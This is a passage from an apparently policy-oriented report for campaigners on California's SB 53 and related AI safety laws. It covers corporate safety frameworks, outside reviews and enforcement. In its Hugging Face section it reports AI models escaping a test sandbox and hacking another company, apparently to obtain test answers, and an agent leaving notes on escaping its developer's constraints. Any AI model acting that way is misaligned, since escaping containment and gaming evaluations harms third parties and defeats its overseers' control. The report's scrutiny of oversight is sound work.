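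xAI's wording was weaker still. It outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. If a developer used that phrase throughout a statutory framework, the duty to comply with it would have little effect, since the company could truthfully report that it had chosen not to use a procedure.

### Why two companies keep two documents

Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its compliance framework would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI similarly says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes and doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

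These are sensible reasons. A safety team may want to try a new threshold for a risk that no legislature has considered, and revise it three months later if the tests turn out to be poor. Doing this would be slower in a document that lawyers have to check against the laws of several jurisdictions.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks a promise in its statutory document violates the law. This gives both companies another reason to keep ambitious promises out of that document, though neither mentions legal exposure.

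| | Statutory framework | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does SB 53 make the company follow it? | Yes | No |
| What does the company risk by breaking it? | Up to $1 million per violation | Bad publicity, and legal trouble if it misled people |
| Must it publish reasons for a change? | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | No |
| Can it withdraw the document? | Only if it publishes another that complies | Yes, at any time |

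A company that tells the public it is following its voluntary policy when it knows it isn't might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company selling shares also has to be careful about what it tells investors. But these rules concern honesty, so a company that openly drops a promise doesn't break them.

OpenAI's two documents show how this can affect a particular promise. Its statutory framework sorts biological and chemical risks into three tiers, and the definition of the highest tier matches, word for word, the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework that METR quoted in December 2025. That version of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The statutory framework has no such rule, and its firm promise is about deployment.

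The difference now matters in practice because GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI developed a successor with weak safeguards and never released it, it might break its voluntary policy without breaking its statutory framework. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI may approve "continued development" only when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it must otherwise stop. But SB 53 would be much easier to enforce if OpenAI had copied the rule into the framework along with the threshold.

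SB 53 took effect five months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI was complying during those months, another document must have served as the framework the law requires. If that was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's promises in it were enforceable until May, and the new document may have made them voluntary again. A campaign should therefore find out which document was binding on the date of any decision it wants to challenge.

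### Whether the laws led to more disclosure

Anthropic argued in its December post that SB 53 would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But critics of mandatory disclosure worry that companies will publish only what the law requires and let everything else lapse.

The laws have widened the range of risks that companies write about. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI's voluntary policy covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its statutory framework adds harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological threats, and loss of control more generally. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider all of these, so the law probably led to the additions. Anthropic's compliance framework lists sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. For the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of the time, METR listed only weapons,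 cyber operations and automated AI research.

More topics don't always mean much more information. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it.

The evidence on governance is mixed. The EU's rules probably led OpenAI to disclose that its Irish board oversees systemic risk, a fact it had little other reason to publish. But the statutory framework contains less detail about how OpenAI decides whether to launch than the voluntary policy it refers to. This is what one would expect if lawyers remove details that could later count against the company.

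Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has withdrawn its voluntary policy, and Anthropic has added long risk reports that no law requires it to publish. According to its contents list, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model and a process for reviewing models before the company uses them internally. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of such internal assessments to Cal OES, but these summaries are confidential.

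The August report also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he now thought his earlier skepticism of these reports was wrong, because Anthropic was revealing much that it didn't have to. He added that this depended on the company not leaving out the worst of it, which nobody outside could check.

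The publicity about the filters is also a reason voluntary disclosure might not last. A rival that had the same problem but published nothing would have avoided the headline. A company's communications staff could cite this example to argue against publishing the next report, and only the company's own policy would require it.

Despite predictions, the two companies that disclose the most have so far not cut their disclosures to the legal minimum. But they are poor evidence for the rest of the industry, because a company that published little before 2026 has less to withdraw and more to gain from stopping at the minimum.

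### The weakened commitments to pause

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their commitments while companies were publishing fuller frameworks. This timing does not show that the laws caused both the fuller disclosure and the weaker commitments, though companies may have disclosed more because they had to and promised less because promises had become risky.

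There is a good case that the law led companies to publish fuller frameworks, since they did so around the legal deadlines. Only the timing suggests that it also led to the removal of pause commitments, and some evidence points the other way. A company worried about SB 53's penalties would remove a risky promise from its statutory framework and keep it in its voluntary policy, where the penalties don't apply, but Anthropic removed its pause commitment from its voluntary policy.

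A lawyer might still have worried that a court would treat the voluntary policy as part of the framework, as could happen with OpenAI's Appendix B. Executives might also have felt that a law made their own promises less necessary. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that a promise to stop is easy to keep while models are far from the threshold, but much harder when they approach it and rivals won't stop too. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

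All four companies faced the same laws, the same competition and rapidly improving models at the same time, so comparing the companies can't show which of these caused the changes. Internal records from the weeks when they made the changes would be much better evidence.

Some of those records should exist at Anthropic. When it introduced the policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A campaign could ask whether that rule still applied in February 2026, what advice the trustees gave, and when they first saw the new version. If the commitment to pause had been in the statutory framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a justification for removing it, but not the trustees' advice.

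Anthropic's December argument about quietly abandoning commitments is therefore true only of commitments in a company's statutory framework. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, and the law did not cover that change.

### What METR found about Anthropic's August report

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's published account matches what it knows. The clearest example concerns the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Because the policy is voluntary, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to justify the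 new version, although the August report has a section on the changes.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a more detailed private version, and Brinsa (2026) compared the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

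METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

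Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its central estimate, and METR didn't accuse the company of lying. But with a threshold of two, the difference between 1.97 and "not yet" 2 matters a great deal, and the public version left out the company's own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Readers of the August report had no way to discover that doubt.

METR also assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, and most of the team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting that the finding covers only tasks that someone can specify and grade.

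The estimate is uncertain. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it. It thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, a figure it called subjective. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic had warned in its share filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

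### Redactions and the reviewers' terms

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

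That reason deserves some weight, because publishing a training method that makes research much faster could help every other developer reach the same dangerous capabilities sooner. But the same details are commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects Anthropic's lead. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

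In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

METR's contract with Anthropic gave readers some protection by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify redactions in its own framework, and METR obtained something similar for an outside review that no law required.

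Reviewers don't always get such good terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed a different part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, outsiders can't know whether the published reviews are typical, because they might never hear about the ones it blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future reviews.

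How much a company redacts also depends on how sensitive the subject is. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Evidence about the speed of a company's research is more useful to its rivals, which probably explains why Anthropic removed so much of it in November. A campaign that asks for outside review of *decisions* about safety could expect fewer redactions, since details such as when a committee saw a test result won't help anyone train a model.

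Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to make them in the public version.

None of these reviews audited governance. METR compared what Anthropic had written with benchmark scores, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, so it could show that the private report was less certain than the public one. METR's published findings don't cover who approved the public wording, or whether the two directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee had read the private version. A campaign could ask Anthropic both questions without requesting any of the redacted evidence.

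Mowshowitz noted that the Trust can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so by August. The trustees may have seen no need for one, particularly if they knew that METR was already involved.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not catch a similar discrepancy, because they test compliance with the statutory framework. The threshold that METR examined is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so unless the statutory framework has an equivalent, an auditor could approve the company's compliance without considering whether it had crossed that threshold.

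## What to do when a required disclosure is missing, vague or broken

Only a public official can make a developer comply with SB 53, but a campaign that suspects a breach can do much of the groundwork. It can quote the exact promise, collect evidence that the company broke it, find out which authority has power over that promise and what that authority could win, and then take the quote and the evidence to that authority.

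The best-known complaint so far, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, ran into problems at the first of these steps because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company had promised.

### Finding the exact promise

A complaint should quote a particular sentence from the document that bound the company on the day in question. Companies revise their frameworks, so it is worth saving a dated copy of every version. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework but not to keep the old one online.

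A complaint about a missing document also has to show that the company owed one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, looked into in February 2026. Google had updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

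Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it, though SB 53 requires that report by the day of deployment. But the evidence for this is a benchmark score and a release date, and Google could also reply that a reasoning mode isn't a "substantially modified" model, a phrase the act doesn't define.

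### The GPT-5.3-Codex case

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing the risks and required safeguards for models rated High. For cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, with no other condition. The risk column adds the condition of long-range autonomy, which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It warns that "in conjunction with" this autonomy, a model that could get past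 OpenAI's technical controls might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by launching the model without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said that the safeguards apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown none, based on indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

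OpenAI had already published the core of this defense in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard answers one of the risks beside it, and the only risk there that involves a model evading control depends on long-range autonomy. But if the drafters had wanted a second condition on the safeguard, they could easily have written one. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with that capability is rated High in any category, so the cybersecurity line would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

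The critics' reading is the more natural one. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. An older reading may be better evidence because it predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the framework's April 2025 version, agreed with the critics' reading by listing misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but hedged with "probably".

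OpenAI's defense also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. It also reported there that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, though it isn't the same as running an attack alone from start to finish.

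OpenAI conceded that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. If the critics are right about the wording, it is hard to see how OpenAI complied.

The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February. It probably was, because OpenAI didn't publish its separate statutory framework until May.

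Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). By early December, he had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. He may have looked into the complaint and dropped it, or may still be investigating.

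### How vague wording protects a company

Because the wording was unclear, OpenAI could decide what its promise meant after it had seen the test results and knew when it wanted to launch. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in a passage Gallagher quotes that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a company under such pressure can reinterpret a vague promise more easily than a precise one, without anyone lying.

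By describing its note as a clarification, OpenAI also avoided having to justify it as a material change to its framework. The change looks material if critics are right that the note removed a safeguard from a whole class of models, but on OpenAI's reading the note changed nothing.

Vagueness also helps a company accused of violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because the company can more easily defend either reading of an ambiguous framework as reasonable and made in good faith.

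The Attorney General might be able to say how a vague framework should be read. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same principle could apply to frameworks because a developer writes its framework alone. SB 53 doesn't say whether it does, and no court has yet ruled.

A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so no penalty was possible. But anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two published figures, and xAI had to explain it, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

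The best time for a campaign to challenge an ambiguous promise is before a launch that depends on it, because a company that has publicly said which reading it accepts will find it awkward to switch to the other one later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

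The state concluded that the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, noted. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | Neither happened, as far as is publicly known |
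| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Nobody has reported harm anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

KQED interprets the exclusion for tests as covering the evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too generous to the company, since OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive their own developer. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception, so the state's conclusion is defensible.

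Earlier events may fit the fourth kind better. A group of state attorneys general cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes inside OpenAI's systems, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported this to Cal OES, because incident reports are confidential.

An incident that a developer doesn't have to report can still reveal that it has broken its own framework. Several experts thought the July models had reached "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. One route to that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had met the standard on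 a plain reading, but that OpenAI might argue the flaws they exploited weren't severe enough. Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical and got no direct answer (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

In February Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and in July as voluntary. Both descriptions may be right, because between those dates OpenAI published its statutory framework, which omits the promise to halt development. Johnston pointed out that the July models had worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer say, as it had in February, that its models lacked long-range autonomy.

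### What the attorneys general did

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. None of their states has a law like SB 53, so they relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it was able to run one safely, and to make sure no employee suffered for whistleblowing.

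They also told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, and anything on how the company oversees the safety of its tests. If an employee warned a safety committee before July, the request covers that warning. OpenAI didn't have to hand anything over, but if a lawsuit followed, a court could punish it for destroying the records.

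Alabama went further that month and issued a subpoena, which does compel a company to respond. The state's Attorney General announced the subpoena on August 21 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI said it would give the relevant authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

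Bonta also subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported, and he sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. Anyone citing this as the first lawsuit under SB 53 should check which laws the complaint relies on, because those accusations would fit California's general laws on unfair and deceptive business practices just as well.

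### OpenAI's request to change the law

On the day Alabama announced its subpoena, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it hadn't supported until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposal. SB 53 would cover models still in training or testing, and developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to improve their security throughout a model's development.

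The definition closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. It might leave out a model that escaped its test environment without affecting anyone else, though that would be a useful warning. The proposal, as reported, does not cover who inside a company approves a dangerous test. Calvin welcomed the request anyway, because many policymakers still find it strange that a model can be dangerous before its release.

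No amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to change anything. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, but by September he was saying that the governor should have signed his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047.

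### Where evidence can come from

The two OpenAI cases came to light in different ways. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, critics compared two documents on the company's own website, and they would have had much less evidence without the note in the system card. A developer's own publications are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they are also the easiest for the developer to cut back.

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on July 16, before anyone had publicly named OpenAI's models as the cause. A victim has its own records and no reason to protect the developer, but when a breach stays inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it. When KQED wrote about model escapes in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any, though Meta followed within days. The other developers' silence doesn't mean their models have never escaped.

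Outside evaluators can add technical detail after an incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each assessed what the agents had done, and METR published its findings on August 26.

Legislators can also ask questions. A single member of Congress can't compel a company to answer, but the company takes a serious risk if it misleads one. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the July incidents and got a reply on August 31. In a follow-up letter, his office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released its logs. The reply still revealed significant security errors, including a badly isolated test environment.

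A subpoena or lawsuit can uncover much more. If Bonta's case proceeds, his lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath. They might learn who approved the test and whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about it, which no framework or system card would reveal. A campaign can't direct the case, but it can send the state's lawyers a short list of governance questions that fit their investigation.

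### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees know the most, but SB 53 protects them less as whistleblowers than its supporters hoped. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

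The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter on October 8, they wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

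An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules the researchers were working under. But even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not help them much. If one of them told METR about a serious danger, the law wouldn't cover the disclosure, however accurate or important it was, because it protects reports to certain officials and colleagues but not to outside evaluators.

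A researcher who had raised the same danger with a manager would have a better case, if they counted as a covered employee. But OpenAI could still win by proving it would have dismissed them anyway, and a breach of confidentiality might be reason enough.

OpenAI employees asked in 2024 for a protected way to take concerns to a suitable independent organization. SB 53 doesn't provide one. A campaign that receives information from an employee should know this, because it may be encouraging a disclosure that gets the person fired. A covered employee is safer reporting to the Attorney General first, and getting legal advice before speaking to anyone else.

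The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. No law requires these bodies to answer it or to tell the public whether they discussed it.

### Choosing an authority

| Problem | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A large frontier developer has no framework, breaks it, or misleads the public about it | California's Attorney General | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
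| A large frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident | California's Attorney General. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES | The same |
| A developer punishes a covered employee for a protected report | The employee | Sue, and recover attorney's fees |
| A developer breaches its duties under the EU's AI Act | The AI Office | Demand information, restrict the model or impose a fine |
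| A company misleads consumers | The attorney general of any affected state | Issue subpoenas and sue |
| OpenAI breaks the conditions of its restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Demand documents and go to court |
| A company selling shares misleads investors | The SEC, or the investors | Seek penalties or damages |

The attorneys general of New York and Illinois will have similar powers once their states' acts take effect. New York will probably be the best place to file a complaint about vagueness because its act is worded more strictly.

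A campaign can send one complaint to several authorities without deciding which legal theory they should use. The first officials to act against OpenAI in August came from states with no frontier AI law. A complaint based only on SB 53's incident rules would have failed, because California had concluded that those rules didn't apply.

### What a violation can cost

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every launch, but launches one model without a review. In California, that is one violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. If it skipped the review for ten launches, the maximum would presumably be $10 million. The act doesn't explain how to count a failure that lasts for months, so the Attorney General might argue that each day or each model is a separate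 violation.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million. Fines in California would reach that amount only after 600 violations at the maximum of $1 million each. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The EU could fine a startup with €100 million in sales up to 15% of its turnover, while SB 53's penalty clause would not allow any fine.

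These are maximums. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, but the European Commission would have to show that skipping the review breached a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It would also have to set a fine in proportion to the breach. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

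Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion at the time. The sum is small for such a company, but a lawsuit also exposes internal documents, worries customers, and has to be disclosed in a share prospectus if investors would care about it. For a campaign that wants disclosure, the documents may be more useful than the fine.

### Whether SB 53 works without verification

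*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the fullest case against the law. SB 53 requires companies to keep their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check that they do. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects it only in fairly egregious cases. A company could also, without breaking the law, write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a promise by publishing a new framework.

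The GPT-5.3-Codex case supports the point about verification, because no independent party could examine how OpenAI was using the model internally, or decide what the framework meant before the launch. Ten months later, the public still doesn't know whether any official has tried to do either.

An audit like the one Illinois will require might have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place, but it wouldn't necessarily have resolved the dispute over the wording. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading would have found no breach. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's statutory framework demands so little that the company would probably pass any audit against it. She wants an independent body to write the standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies.

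The best argument for SB 53's approach is that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks it may be a strength that the law doesn't prescribe them, because the technology is changing faster than legislators can write rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" that should generate evidence for later policies. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government hears about serious incidents. Several people who worked on their guide, including Ball as an adviser, have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Cal OES, so they have some stake in the outcome.

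The two sides disagree less than it seems. ARI also calls SB 53 a good first step, and mainly objects to making it a national standard that Congress might not update for years. The law has already had some effect. Before 2026, a company accused of breaking its safety framework risked only bad publicity, whereas OpenAI had to insist that it was complying with a statute. But as a first step, the law depends on a reliable supply of evidence, and so far most of the evidence has come from companies that chose to publish it, a company that was hacked, and people who lost their jobs.

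The first official figures are due from January 2027, in anonymized reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General. If Cal OES counts only incidents that meet the legal definition, it will leave out the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a total of zero would reflect the definition more than how the models behaved. The Department of Technology's review of the act's definitions doesn't cover the one for critical safety incidents. Unless the legislature changes it, developers wouldn't have to report a similar escape in 2027 either.

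## Wording requests for what the law leaves out

Campaigns often ask for things that nobody can check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to empower their trust and safety teams. The commitments didn't say how to judge whether a company had kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53%, but a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or only that it had published nothing.

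One recommendation is that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit the company it is addressed to, and let the public check it, for example through a report six months later.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for questions about control of AI. An answer must give a named person, a date and a number that someone else could measure. It must also identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in this, and they acknowledge that theory can't show that their measures will work. The demand for a single name also fits badly where a committee decides by vote, so a campaign should ask for the record of the vote in those cases.

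The six requests below follow both sets of advice. They all use the same date, March 31, 2027, and the same place, the web page where the company posts its safety framework. The company should also update its answers on powers, overruling and membership within ten business days of any change.

### The powers of each body

> For each board, committee, trust or staff group with a role in decisions to train, use internally or release a frontier model, state which decisions it can block alone, which it can only delay and for how long, and which it can only advise on. For each power, quote the clause that grants it and state when the group last used or rehearsed it, or that it never has.

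The quoted clause is the evidence, because anyone can compare it with the company's other descriptions of the same body.

A company could technically comply by giving a committee a real veto over a category that almost no launch falls into. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about lists of triggers written so that they never apply. A campaign can guard against this by asking the company to apply its definition to its last five launches and list those that would have gone to the committee. At OpenAI, the same exercise would help show what the company means by "safety and security decisions", the undefined phrase on which the Foundation's authority depends.

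### Overruling a body

> State who can overrule each body, by what vote, whether they must give written reasons, and whom they must tell and by when. Include any power to dissolve the body, change its members or rewrite its rules.

The last sentence matters because a chief executive who can't reverse a committee's decision might be able to replace its members and ask again. The evidence is in the bylaws and the committee's own rules or, at Anthropic, in the trust agreement.

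A company could also answer that only the parent's board can overrule the committee, without mentioning that the same people sit on the subsidiary's board. It should therefore state how many people sit on both boards.

### Members and conflicts of interest

> Name each member. State who appointed them and when, when their term ends, and who can remove them and on what grounds. State whether they work for the company, and whether they or a close relative have a financial interest in the company, its main investors or its suppliers. Give the value of any such interest in bands. When a member leaves, state whether they resigned, were removed or reached the end of their term.

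Outsiders can check many of the names and dates against corporate registers, share filings and charity tax returns. Financial interests are harder to check, so each member should sign the statement personally.

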